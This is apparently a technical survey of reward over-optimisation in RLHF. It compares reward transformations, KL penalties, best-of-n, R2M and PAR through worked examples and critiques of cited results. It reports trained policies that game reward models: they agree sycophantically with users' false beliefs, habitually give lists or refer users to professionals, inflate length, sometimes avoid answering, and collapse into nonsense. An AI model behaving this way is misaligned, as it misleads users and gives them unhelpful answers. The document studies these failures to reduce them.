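The factor 1 + n log u is negative below u = e^(−1/n) and positive above it. Raising n slightly therefore moves probability from responses below that quantile to responses above it. True reward stops rising when the responses that gain probability are, on a weighted average, no better than those that lose it. For B, this happens when (n + 10)² = 5(n + 1)², which gives n ≈ 6.3. At n = 6 the boundary is u ≈ 0.85, close to the quantile where B's true reward starts to fall.

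The location of the peak depends on where the errors lie. If true reward is u − 0.5u¹⁰⁰, the largest error is still 0.5, but true reward declines as u rises only among the top 4% of responses, compared with the top 16% on B. True reward then peaks at 0.87 when n = 15.

According to Khalaf and colleagues, the slopes of t(u) at its two ends determine how the average true reward changes as n grows. If true reward rises with the score among the worst-scoring responses and falls among the best-scoring ones, the average peaks and then declines. They also state that the average has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward, which is too strong. With t(u) = u − u⁵ + 0.2u⁵⁰, the average rises to 0.39 at n = 2, falls to 0.17 around n = 70 and then climbs slowly towards 0.2. The slope is positive at both ends, so their rule would predict steady improvement. The limit of one turning point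 does hold when t(u) rises and then falls only once, as on B.

True reward can keep rising during optimisation even when the reward model makes random errors. If true rewards and errors are independent and normally distributed, responses with higher proxy scores are still better on average, and true reward rises more slowly than proxy reward. True reward falls only if, somewhere near the top of the proxy's range, responses with higher scores are worse on average.

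Khalaf and colleagues built such an error into an experiment with a single prompt. They generated 60,000 responses with a small language model and set the true reward equal to the proxy reward, except among the top-scoring responses, where they made it fall as the proxy reward rose. As n grew, the true reward under best-of-n climbed and then collapsed. They also tried soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ · score). A well-chosen λ avoided much of the loss. Even when only the top 5% of responses were misordered, soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from roughly n = 50 onwards.

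Their larger experiment used 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each, scored by a gold reward model and by small proxies trained on its preferences. True reward peaked and then declined with some proxies, but fell from the start with others, for which the base policy was best. The researchers chose one setting for each proxy and applied it to all prompts, so the averages don't show how much the turning point varied from prompt to prompt. The data would suit a study of that variation, since every response has both gold and proxy scores.

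Measuring the size of the errors on each prompt would not be enough to predict the turning point. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) defines an error for each prompt that depends on the strength of optimisation. Under weak optimisation, this error equals the mean squared difference between true and proxy reward over the base policy's responses. As optimisation gets stronger, it grows towards the largest squared difference on any response, going from 0.012 to 0.25 on prompt B.

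That growth reflects a real danger, since a selector that takes only the top few responses may pick the ones with the worst errors. However, a prompt with true reward u − 0.5(1 − u)¹⁰ has the same error as B at every strength. Its errors are among the lowest-scoring responses, so true reward rises all the way to 1. The measure is useful for a worst-case guarantee, but it doesn't distinguish this harmless prompt from B.

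### One KL penalty, two reward spreads

In RLHF, prompts also reach their turning points at different times because the optimal policy moves further on prompts with a larger reward spread. Under the same penalty β, one prompt can still be underfitted while another is already over-optimised, even if the reward model's errors on the two are identical at every quantile.

The covariance rule of Shapira and colleagues also holds for each further small increase in 1/β, with the covariance taken under the current optimal policy. True reward therefore rises as long as that policy's higher-scoring responses tend to be better. It peaks when this covariance reaches zero, which can happen even if the covariance under the base policy was strongly positive.

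Two invented prompts have the same true reward as B, u − 0.5u¹⁰, and evenly spread proxy scores. The scores range over 0.2 points on one prompt and 4 points on the other.

| Score range | True reward, base policy | True reward at β = 0.1 | β at the peak | True reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.025 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.5 | 0.66 |

At β = 0.1 the two prompts have almost the same true reward, but the narrow one is underfitted and the wide one is over-optimised. Lowering β would increase the true reward on the narrow prompt and reduce it on the wide one, and raising β would do the reverse.

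### Traits that high-scoring answers share

An error near the top of the ranking often comes from a trait that many high-scoring responses share. The formula of Shapira and colleagues for agreement with a user's false belief, a form of sycophancy, applies to any such trait. If a share p of base responses has the trait, that share changes at the optimum by

p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z(x)

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over base responses with the trait, m₀ is the same average over those without it, and Z(x) is the average over all of them. The trait spreads if m₁ is larger than m₀. A similar formula holds exactly for best-of-n, with u^(n−1) in place of exp(r/β). Under both methods, stronger optimisation gives more weight to the top of the ranking, so a trait that is over-represented there becomes more common.

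Because of the factor p(1 − p), the same reward model bias affects prompts differently. If agreeing responses always score 1 point more than corrections, then at β = 1 their share rises from 50% to 73% on one prompt and from 2% to 5% on another. But at β = 0.2, the share on the second prompt would reach 75%.

The bias can come from the annotators. If the Bradley–Terry model fits their preferences exactly, the average score gap between agreeing and correcting responses equals the average log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing one. This average differs between prompts, and it can be a poor predictor of what strong optimisation does. In another invented case, 90% of agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% win only 1% of the time. The log-odds average −0.09, so corrections score slightly higher on average. But most agreeing responses score 0.4 points above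 the corrections, and optimisation soon makes the others rare. If the base policy agrees half the time, the optimal policy agrees 57% of the time at β = 1 and 87% at β = 0.2.

The opposite can happen too. Shapira and colleagues give an example in which weak optimisation increases agreement, but stronger optimisation favours a few corrections with very high scores.

To see how common the bias is, the researchers added a user's wrong guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models of roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on about 30–40% of prompts, and this figure was similar for all three model sizes.

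They then split the prompts by the sign of this gap and applied best-of-n to another model's responses. As n grew, the selected responses agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreement scored higher, and less often on the rest. The same reward model therefore made the policy more truthful on one group of prompts and less truthful on the other, changes that would partly cancel in an average over both groups. A model trained with PPO also agreed with users more often than its SFT starting point, but this comparison covered all the prompts together.

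These are group results, so they don't give a turning point for any single prompt. The researchers instructed the model to support the user in half of the responses and to put accuracy first in the other half, so the reward models may have responded partly to differences in tone or length. The best-of-n test is more convincing because the measured gap still predicted the direction of change when the responses were generated without those instructions.

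Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of every agreeing response on prompts with a false belief. The penalty that just prevents agreement from growing on prompt x is

max(0, β · log(m₁/m₀))

which is 0.30 points in the last example at β = 1. They consider a separate penalty for each prompt too expensive and unlikely to generalise, so they also derive a single penalty for all such prompts. They cite earlier work in which a shared penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n, but they did not test their own version. A shared penalty would probably be too strong on some prompts and too weak on others. The prompt-specific one also does nothing for a prompt on which the base policy already agrees with the false belief 98% of the time, because it only prevents an increase.

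### Letting the reward model follow the policy

A fixed reward model was trained on responses that may look little like those the policy generates late in training. One remedy is to keep updating the reward model, which means it is no longer fixed. Retraining all of it at every step would take a lot of compute. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia et al., 2026) describes R2M, a method that needs less compute.

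R2M gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers the policy computes while processing a response. A small added module combines these states with the reward model's own representation of the response, and the final layer turns the result into a score. After each policy update, R2M trains only this module and the final layer. The score depends mostly on the original representation at first, and the combined one gradually gains weight.

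R2M uses no new human labels. For each prompt, it trains the reward model to prefer the highest-scoring response in the current group over the lowest-scoring one. This could entrench an existing error, because on prompt B the highest-scoring response in a large group is often one that the reward model overrates. Any correction would have to come from the information that the hidden states add.

The researchers tested R2M with GRPO and with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's score with the average score of the other responses in its group. The table gives win rates, which are adjusted for length on AlpacaEval 2 but not for summaries of Reddit posts.

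| Task and policy | Algorithm | Fixed reward model | R2M |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3 8B | GRPO | 29.5% | 35.6% |
| AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3 8B | RLOO | 28.4% | 34.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2, Qwen2.5 3B | GRPO | 22.7% | 25.8% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | RLOO | 75.3% | 81.6% |

Updating only the final layer, without hidden states, gave 31.0% in the Llama 3 experiment with RLOO. Replacing the hidden states with random noise gave 25.4%, so the information in them seems to matter. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6% in the Llama 3 run. R2M policies moved further from the base policy than those trained with RLOO alone, so the gains are not simply the result of a more cautious policy.

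Huang and colleagues interpret this as better resistance to over-optimisation. Higher final win rates are consistent with that interpretation, but they could also come from faster improvement on prompts that were never over-optimised. Distinguishing the two explanations would require tracking true reward during training on the prompts where it had previously declined.

R2M includes a loss that is relevant to underfitted prompts. The researchers noticed that the reward model often gave nearly identical scores to all responses in a group, especially late in training, so they added this loss, which was meant to enlarge the differences. Removing it lowered the Llama 3 win rate from 34.5% to 32.3%. However, the loss first divides the scores in a group by their standard deviation, so multiplying all the differences by 10 leaves it unchanged. It directly favours groups in which one response stands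 out, however widely the scores are spread.

The researchers argue that random differences cancel out on average and only real ones grow. But a single update can amplify noise when the responses are equally good. The reported win rates pool all prompts, so they don't show whether R2M helped the underfitted ones.

### Minimising the worst-case regret

Another approach leaves the reward model fixed but allows for its errors when choosing the policy. Standard distributionally robust optimisation maximises the policy's worst-case reward over all reward functions within some distance of the proxy. This can be too pessimistic, because a reward function that gives every policy a low reward is of little use for choosing between them.

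Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead minimise the largest regret over a set of plausible reward functions. Regret is how much less reward the chosen policy earns than the best policy under the same reward function. In the version behind their algorithm, a reward function is plausible if its scores on a prompt differ from the proxy scores by at most δ in total.

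For a given policy, the worst case puts all of δ on one response, the one with the largest value of

proxy score − δ · probability of the response

This is a high-scoring response that the policy rarely gives. To limit the regret, the policy has to spread its probability over several good responses instead of putting it all on the one with the top score. The table shows the best policy for three responses with proxy scores of 3, 2.5 and 0.

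| δ | Score 3 | Score 2.5 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| 4 | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| 10 | 45% | 40% | 15% |

As δ grows, the close competitor gets some probability long before the poor response does. On a prompt like B, this could help by keeping some probability on slightly lower-scoring responses, which are better than the top-scoring ones. With an extremely large δ, however, the optimal policy gives nearly equal probability to every possible text, most of which is nonsense. The theory has no KL penalty to pull the policy back towards the base policy.

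Listing every possible response is infeasible, so the practical algorithm works with the group of responses that GRPO samples. It adds a bonus to their proxy scores, with larger bonuses for responses that score highly but have a low probability within the group, and leaves the rest of GRPO unchanged. The best variant reached a peak gold reward of 1.43 on held-out prompts, compared with 1.27 for GRPO, 1.20 for PPO and 0.79 for standard robust optimisation. The last result shows that a method can guard against reward errors and still achieve a lower gold reward than ordinary training.

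That variant also sets δ separately for each prompt, as a constant plus a multiple of the policy's KL divergence from the base policy on that prompt. Wang, Liu and Blanchet justify this with an inequality that bounds the average reward error in terms of the KL divergence and a term that depends only on the base policy. The reward model is more likely to be wrong where the policy has moved far from the base policy, so the method is more conservative there. This suits the example with two score ranges, where the prompt with the wide range is over-optimised because the policy has moved too far on it. The method can't distinguish A from B under best-of-n, because their divergence is always the same even though only B gets worse.

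On an underfitted prompt, the policy has usually moved little, so δ stays near its minimum and training is close to ordinary GRPO. The bonus might still help if the group contains a rare, excellent response, but it would equally reinforce a rare response that the reward model overrates. The peak rewards are reported for the held-out prompts as a whole, so they don't show any effect on underfitted ones. The theory also solves for each prompt separately, and the researchers acknowledge that a real model has to approximate all the solutions with shared parameters.

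## Making high scores count for less: the log-sigmoid transformation

In 2024, Wang and colleagues proposed a single remedy for underfitting and reward hacking. It leaves the reward model and the training algorithm as they are and changes only the number that passes between them. In place of the proxy reward r, the policy trains on

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

where r_ref(x) is the reference reward, a score chosen separately for each prompt. The difference inside the brackets is the centred reward. Well below the reference, u rises almost point for point with r. Above the reference it levels off and never exceeds zero, so the policy gains little by turning a good answer into one with an even higher score.

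### Deriving the formula

Wang and colleagues began with the question of what training is supposed to achieve. Their answer is that the policy should respond as the base policy would, given that the response is good. By Bayes' rule, that distribution is proportional to the base probability of a response times the probability that people would judge it good. Adding an exponent to control the strength of the change gives the target

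π_target(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · p(good | x, y)^(1/β)

At β = 1, this amounts to drawing responses from the base policy until a judge accepts one. At β = 0.5, the acceptance probability is squared, as if each response had to pass two independent judgements.

The ideal optimum for a reward u is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(u(x, y)/β), so it matches this target if

u(x, y) = log p(good | x, y)

This still needs a definition of "good". If annotators had labelled single responses as good or bad, a reward model trained on those labels would predict p(good) directly. A Bradley–Terry model only predicts which of two responses wins a comparison. Wang and colleagues therefore call a response good if it would be preferred to a reference response to the same prompt. That probability is σ(r − r_ref), and its logarithm is the transformed reward. The arbitrary offset C(x) appears in both scores, so it cancels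 in the subtraction.

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar transformation that compares a response with the base policy's whole range of responses instead of a single reference. If the reward is the logarithm of the share of base responses that a response outscores, the optimal policy has the same distribution as best-of-n, with n = 1 + 1/β. Unlike the log-sigmoid transformation, this one depends only on the order of the scores, not on the size of the gaps between them. The difference matters for prompts with little reward spread.

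### Probabilities instead of odds

Under the Bradley–Terry model, exp(r − r_ref) equals p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that a response beats the reference. At β = 1, training on raw rewards therefore reweights each response by its odds of winning, p/(1 − p), while training on transformed rewards reweights it by p.

Wang and colleagues compare two responses that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. The odds are 99 to 1 and 999 to 1, so raw rewards multiply the base policy's ratio of the second response's probability to the first's by about 10. Transformed rewards multiply it by only 1.01, because the win probabilities differ by less than 1%. If the reference is already a good answer, people would hardly notice the difference. The researchers also doubt that a learned reward model can reliably distinguish the two responses, in which case the factor of 10 mostly amplifies noise.

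Both rewards treat low scores almost alike. For example, going from a 1% to a 2% chance of beating the reference doubles the probability and roughly doubles the odds.

The transformation also changes which prompts are worth improving. Suppose the policy could raise its chance of beating the reference from 10% to 20% on one prompt, or from 90% to 99% on another. In raw reward, the first improvement is worth 0.8 points and the second 2.4. After the transformation, the first is worth 0.69 and the second 0.10. An objective that averages over prompts now increases more when the policy improves the poor answer.

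The contrast depends on β, and Wang and colleagues used values well below 1. Their weakest penalties for helpfulness were about 0.088 with raw rewards and 0.020 with transformed ones. At those values, the ideal optimum would favour the 99.9% response by a factor of roughly 250 billion under raw rewards and 1.6 under transformed rewards. PPO stops far short of that optimum, but the raw objective can still strongly favour tiny differences between high-scoring responses.

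### Choosing the reference

The reference should be a good response that the policy can reach, with a score in the range where the reward model's scores are meaningful. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that". A response that gets the same reward as such a refusal has u = log 0.5, or about −0.69. Since u can't exceed zero, no response can improve on the refusal by more than about 0.69, however high its reward.

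A refusal is not a suitable standard for helpfulness, so they instead used the 85th percentile of the base policy's scores on each prompt, estimated from 64 responses per prompt.

If the reference is too high, the transformation has almost no effect. Every response is then on the nearly straight part of the curve, where u is approximately the raw reward minus a constant, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the optimum. With a reference of 8 on a prompt whose base responses average 0, u would still be rising by 0.98 per point of raw reward after a policy had gained 4 points.

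If the reference is too low, training saturates while the answers are still mediocre. With a reference of −4 on the same prompt, an extra point on an average response is worth only 0.018, so the KL penalty easily outweighs it. A developer could reduce β to compensate. But an extra point on a response that scores −2 would still be worth 6.6 times as much as one on an average response, so training would concentrate on removing the worst answers instead of producing better ones.

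Small errors in the reference matter less because the curve bends gradually over several points. On a prompt with a spread of 0.2, an error of half a point in the reference changes the value of an extra point from 0.55 to somewhere between 0.43 and 0.67.

### Training small models on helpfulness and harmlessness

The experiments used two datasets of human preferences about conversational replies, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, with just over 40,000 comparisons each. Wang and colleagues trained the reward models, versions of T5-base with 220 million parameters, on half of each dataset and took prompts for reinforcement learning from the other half. The policy was PaLM-2-XXS, a very small version of Google's PaLM 2. It first went through SFT on the preferred replies in the helpfulness data, and was then trained with PPO for 20,000 steps at each of several penalty strengths.

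Transformed rewards gave higher win rates than raw rewards at every level of divergence, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. This held whether the evaluator was the larger reward model or PaLM 2.

Agreement across the whole range of divergence is good evidence that the benefit isn't just a side effect of training less. But the models were small, and one of the two evaluators was trained on the same preference data as the proxy. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) later compared the method with others using Gemma2-2B and PPO. It also found the method better than raw reward, but worse than PAR, the paper's own transformation.

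### Narrower histograms

A higher win rate doesn't show whether the method reduced underfitting, over-optimisation or both. To find out, Wang and colleagues compared histograms of scores from policies with about the same KL divergence, after subtracting the median SFT score on each prompt. At several levels of divergence, transformed rewards gave more concentrated scores, with fewer very low or very high ones. The researchers interpret the drop in very low scores as less underfitting and the drop in very high scores as less reward hacking.

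This interpretation goes beyond what the histograms measure. The scores come from the same reward model that supplied the training signal, and a policy that receives little extra reward for very high scores will naturally produce fewer of them. The drop in high scores therefore doesn't show whether those scores were undeserved.

Wang and colleagues also examined this more directly by grouping responses by proxy score and plotting the larger reward model's scores for each group. With raw rewards, the larger model's scores did not match the highest proxy scores. This discrepancy was smaller with transformed rewards, particularly at high proxy scores.

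The histograms also pool the responses to all prompts. Suppose half of all centred scores are 0 and half are 4. Training may have failed completely on half the prompts and succeeded on the rest, or every prompt may get a good response half the time. The pooled histogram looks the same in both cases. To show that fewer prompts improved too little, the researchers would have needed to plot each prompt's average gain.

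### Lists and referrals to professionals

Policies that exploit a reward model often settle on a few habits that score well, and Wang and colleagues counted how often two of them occurred. For helpfulness, the habit was formatting answers as lists, which earlier researchers had also observed. For harmlessness, it was telling the user to consult a professional.

They found the second habit by running a topic analysis on the responses of a policy trained on raw rewards, at a divergence of about 14. In the dominant topic, the policy told people with quite different questions to talk to a professional. They then searched all responses for seven words common in this topic, including "therapist", "lawyer" and "police". Policies trained on raw rewards showed both habits more as they moved further from the base policy, and the transformation substantially reduced this.

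These counts are more concrete than the histograms because they don't depend on any reward model's scores. But they are only indirect evidence of over-optimisation, since a list or a referral is sometimes the best answer. The search also began with the raw-reward policy's responses, so it would have missed any pattern that appeared only under transformed rewards.

### Neither half works alone

The method combines two changes, centring and the log-sigmoid. Wang and colleagues tested each separately on the helpfulness task. Centring alone made no difference, and the log-sigmoid alone did worse than raw rewards.

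Without centring, the log-sigmoid uses a score of 0 as the reference on every prompt, so the arbitrary offset affects the transformed rewards. In the earlier example, scores of 1 and 3 on one prompt expressed the same preference as 11 and 13 on another, but the transformed rewards differ by 0.26 on the first prompt and by 0.000014 on the second. The second prompt would have almost no effect on training just because its scores were high.

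On a prompt where every score is far below zero, the log-sigmoid would do nothing, and training could still push the policy toward extreme scores. Balashankar and colleagues scored 100 base responses to each of ten prompts and found that the relationship between a response's score and its rank differed from prompt to prompt. The same score therefore can't represent the same standard on every prompt.

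### What happens to prompts with little spread

The slope of u shows how much an extra point of proxy reward is worth:

slope = σ(r_ref − r)

The slope of the log-sigmoid is close to 1 far below the reference, 0.5 at the reference and close to 0 far above it. Because the slope never exceeds 1, the transformation can shrink a difference between two scores but can't enlarge it. Equal scores stay equal, so they still give the policy nothing to learn from.

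The slope can be worked out directly for the two earlier prompts with normally distributed scores. The figures in this part come from applying the formula in Wang and colleagues' paper to spreads of 0.2 and 2, with the 85th percentile as the reference. They do not appear in the paper itself.

| Prompt | Slope at the average score | Spread of raw scores | Spread of transformed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
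| Narrow, before training | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| Wide, before training | 0.89 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Wide, after gaining 4 points | 0.13 | 2 | 0.58 |

At the start, the transformation weakens the signal on the narrow prompt more than on the wide one. The reference is 0.2 points above the narrow prompt's average, so even ordinary responses to it are near the bend in the curve. On the wide prompt, the reference is 2.1 points above the average, and most responses are on the steep part. The transformation therefore increases the ratio of the wide prompt's spread to the narrow prompt's from 10 to about 14.

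Later, once the wide prompt has gained 4 points, most of its responses are above the reference, so improving them further adds little to their transformed reward. The spread of the wide prompt's transformed rewards is then only about 5 times that of the narrow prompt's. The narrow prompt therefore makes up a larger share of each update than it would under raw rewards, although its own signal has not grown.

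The narrow prompt's scores vary by only a few tenths of a point, and the curve is almost straight over that range. The transformation therefore acts like multiplying these scores by 0.55, which at the ideal optimum is the same as making the penalty β about 1.8 times as large.

With transformed rewards, a β of about 0.24 gives the same average KL divergence as raw rewards with β = 1. The ideal gain is then 0.09 on the narrow prompt and 3.7 on the wide prompt, compared with 0.04 and 4 under raw rewards. The narrow prompt gains more than it does under raw rewards, but the wide prompt still gains about 40 times as much as the narrow one.

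The transformation has its larger effect within the wide prompt. At the raw-reward optimum, this prompt's scores have a spread of 2 around their new average, so 2.3% of the new responses still score below the old average and another 2.3% score more than 8 points above it. At the optimum for transformed rewards, the spread is about 1.1 and each of those shares is below 0.1%. One prompt can therefore produce the same pattern as the published histograms, with fewer very low and very high scores, even though the other prompt remains far behind.

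### Rare good answers and misranked ones

The transformation can even slow learning on a prompt where the policy rarely gives a good answer. In the earlier example with two possible responses, the better one had a probability of 1% and a lead of 2 points. The 85th percentile of the base scores is therefore the worse response's score. Relative to this reference, the worse response has u = −0.69 and the better one has u = −0.13. The transformation thus reduces the lead from 2 points to 0.57, and the gradient shrinks in the same proportion.

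Increasing the better response's raw lead would hardly help, because after the transformation no response can score more than 0.69 above one at the reference. If the reference were an excellent answer written by a person, the ordinary response would be on the steep part of the curve, and the transformation would preserve most of the lead. But the policy must sample the better response before it can learn from it, and no transformation of the scores makes it sample that response more often.

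The log-sigmoid also keeps the order of the scores on every prompt. With a single reward model, best-of-n therefore selects the same response before and after the transformation, even if the reward model overrates that response. In PPO, moving towards an overrated response increases the reward by less than it did before the transformation, but still increases it. With a small enough penalty, the policy will eventually concentrate on that response.

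The transformation protects a prompt more when its top scores are further above the reference. On a prompt where the policy finds responses 6 points above it, an extra point is worth only 0.0025. On the over-optimised prompt discussed earlier, the proxy scores are evenly spread over a range of 4 points. The top score is then only 0.6 points above the reference, the 85th percentile, and an extra point there is still worth 0.35. The transformation therefore protects much less against reward model errors among the base policy's better responses than against errors the policy reaches only by going far beyond them.

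### Several goals in one response

Developers often add up scores from several reward models, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. A high score on one goal can then compensate for a low score on the other, just as a large gain on one prompt can hide the lack of a gain on another. In an earlier workshop paper, *Reward Model Aggregation*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues combined reward models with logical operations and emphasised the choice of reference values.

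In the 2024 version, each reward gets its own reference and the transformed scores are added:

u(x, y) = log σ(r₁ − r₁,ref) + log σ(r₂ − r₂,ref)

If the judgements on the two goals are independent for a given prompt and response, this sum is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good on both. Wang and colleagues compare a response that beats both references 90% of the time with one that beats one reference 45% of the time and the other 99% of the time. The two responses have the same total raw score, but the probability of being good on both goals is 81% for the first and about 45% for the second. At β = 1, using the transformed sum therefore gives the balanced response 1.8 times as much weight as the other.

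The researchers tested this with best-of-n, for n up to 191, and with PPO. They counted a response as a success if it scored above the SFT median on both goals. The transformed sum beat the best weighted sum of raw rewards with both methods, and the two scores were more often similar. The improvement under best-of-n must come from how the goals are combined, since transforming a single reward would not change which response wins. With PPO, the advantage was largest at high divergence, where the policies trained on raw sums showed more reward hacking.

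### Raising the stakes for low scores

The log-sigmoid emphasises low scores and flattens high ones. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) separates these two effects in a related transformation. This transformation doubles the slope below a threshold and replaces scores above it with a logarithm, which flattens more slowly than the log-sigmoid. The idea comes from economic models in which a person with very little of something benefits most from getting more.

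They trained Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, on the sum of a helpfulness reward and a harmlessness reward, transforming only the harmlessness reward. A larger model then compared the trained model's responses with those of a policy trained on the raw sum. In the table, ties count as half a win and 0.5 means no difference.

| Version | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Both changes | 0.61 | 0.52 |
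| Flattened high scores only | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Steeper slope for low scores only | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The steeper slope seems to have mattered more. With flattening alone, the policy often avoided answering, and its helpfulness fell sharply. With the steeper slope alone, it was better than the raw-sum policy on both goals.

The policy trained on the raw sum also had obvious faults. Asked for hot dog toppings other than ketchup and mustard, it named none, wished the user a great day and said it was not a doctor. Maura-Rivero and colleagues attribute such replies to phrases that raised one of the two scores.

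The comparison doesn't show which half of the log-sigmoid produces its benefits. When two rewards are summed, doubling part of the harmlessness reward also gives harmlessness more weight relative to helpfulness, which can't happen with a single reward. The researchers also used a threshold of zero on every prompt, the same choice that had made the log-sigmoid worse than raw reward in the earlier ablation. They chose zero after trying several settings, so it may simply have been a reasonable level for their harmlessness model's scores.

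Doubling the slope would strengthen the signal for a narrow prompt whose scores were all below the threshold. It would do the same for a wide prompt whose scores were all below the threshold, so the ratio between their spreads would not change.

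## Other ways to put prompts on a common scale

The log-sigmoid transformation flattens a prompt's high scores, but it can't enlarge the differences on a prompt whose scores are close together. Three other methods also compare each response with base-policy responses to the same prompt. Contrastive rewards remove only the prompt's level, the arbitrary height of its scores. Preference as Reward (PAR) removes the level and flattens extreme scores in both directions. Quantile calibration replaces scores with ranks, which also gives every prompt the same spread.

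### Subtracting the level

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, sampled up to five base responses to each prompt before training. They averaged the scores of these responses and subtracted the average from every score the policy later received on that prompt. This average is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the formula for π*, as the offset C(x) does, even if it comes from a single unrepresentative response.

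PPO may still take a different path towards that optimum. It trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward, and reinforces each response according to how far its reward exceeds the prediction. Suppose the critic predicts 5 on every prompt early in training. If the responses to one prompt score around 11, PPO makes all of them more likely, and if the responses to another score around 1, it makes all of them less likely. These effects cancel out over many samples, but they add noise until the critic has learned the typical reward for each prompt. Subtracting the baseline removes most of this noise from the start. GRPO and RLOO already compare each response with others to the same prompt, so contrastive rewards change nothing for them.

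Shen and colleagues trained Llama 7B models to compare contrastive rewards with ordinary PPO. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and people decided the pairs where its verdicts were inconsistent or tied. On harmlessness, contrastive rewards won 32% of comparisons and lost 15%. On summaries of Reddit posts, they won 59% and lost 31%, although the published shares, including ties, add up to 103%. On helpfulness, the paper reports leads of both 23 and 18.5 percentage points for what appears to be the same comparison. Contrastive rewards also beat PPO when scored by two outside reward models, but by different margins. On the combined helpfulness and harmlessness data, their win rate was 54% under one model and 77% under the other.

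When Wang and colleagues subtracted a reference score and changed nothing else, performance did not change. They ran PPO long enough, by their account, to converge, so the critic had time to learn each prompt's level. Shen and colleagues also changed more than the level. They dropped a common step that divides rewards by their running standard deviation, having found that it slowed learning, and multiplied the contrastive reward by

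λ = running average of raw rewards / running average of contrastive rewards

Multiplying rewards by λ has the same effect on the optimum as dividing the KL penalty β by λ, so the better results may come partly from a weaker penalty. If raw rewards average 3 and contrastive rewards average 0.5, λ is 6. If the same reward model gave every response 10 more points, the contrastive rewards would stay the same but λ would rise to 26. The arbitrary reward level that the subtraction removed would then affect training again through λ.

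Shen and colleagues also argue that contrastive rewards reduce the influence of prompts on which the reward model is unreliable. In their simplified analysis, responses are either good or bad, and the reward model sometimes mislabels them. If it mislabels a share c₀ of the bad responses and c₁ of the good ones, the expected contrastive reward scales with 1 − c₀ − c₁. However, raw rewards have the same property, because the average score gap between good and bad responses is 1 − c₀ − c₁ with or without a baseline.

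Their most relevant experiment for uneven improvement split the prompts by the average score of their base responses. With contrastive rewards, scores tended to improve more on the low-scoring prompts. Regression to the mean alone would produce this pattern if the same base responses were used both to sort the prompts and to measure the gains. The gains are also in reward-model scores, so they don't show that the answers got better.

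### Flattening both ends

Fu and colleagues proposed PAR in 2025 and have since revised their paper. Their reward is

PAR reward = average of σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) over base responses y′

Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is how often the new response should beat a base response. They used ten base responses per prompt, though training with one worked about as well.

With a single reference, PAR uses the probability of winning, while the log-sigmoid method uses its logarithm. The table shows how much an extra point of proxy reward adds under each method.

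| Centred reward | PAR | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.98 |
| −2 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The PAR and log-sigmoid rewards treat very good responses almost identically but very bad ones in opposite ways. Raising a response's chance of beating the reference from 1% to 2% adds 0.01 to the PAR reward and 0.69 to the log-sigmoid reward. PAR may therefore do little to improve responses far below the reference.

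At the start of training this is a minor problem, because the references are the base policy's own responses. An average response then gets a reward of about 0.5 and a terrible one gets almost 0, so training still makes the terrible one less likely. The problem matters when nearly all responses to a prompt are far below the reference. This could happen if the reference were an expert's answer, or if training on other prompts had made the policy much worse on this one. Improving from 6 points below the reference to 4 points below then adds only about 0.016 to the PAR reward, so training pushes the policy only weakly towards better responses.

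### PAR and log-sigmoid in the same test

Fu and colleagues compared several methods on Gemma2-2B. They trained it with PPO on about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback, using a reward model that ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly. They then used DeepSeek-V3 to compare the trained policies with the SFT model on AlpacaEval 2 and to score them on MT-Bench.

| Method | Length-adjusted win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
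|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 50% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Unshaped reward | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Clipping | 0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| Min-max | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

The model trained on unshaped rewards collapsed, with a win rate of 0.1%. When asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, it wrote about "celestial gardens" and "cosmic threads". The log-sigmoid method avoided this collapse but did not prevent reward hacking. Its proxy reward kept rising while its win rate fell, and it finished slightly below the SFT model on the length-adjusted measure.

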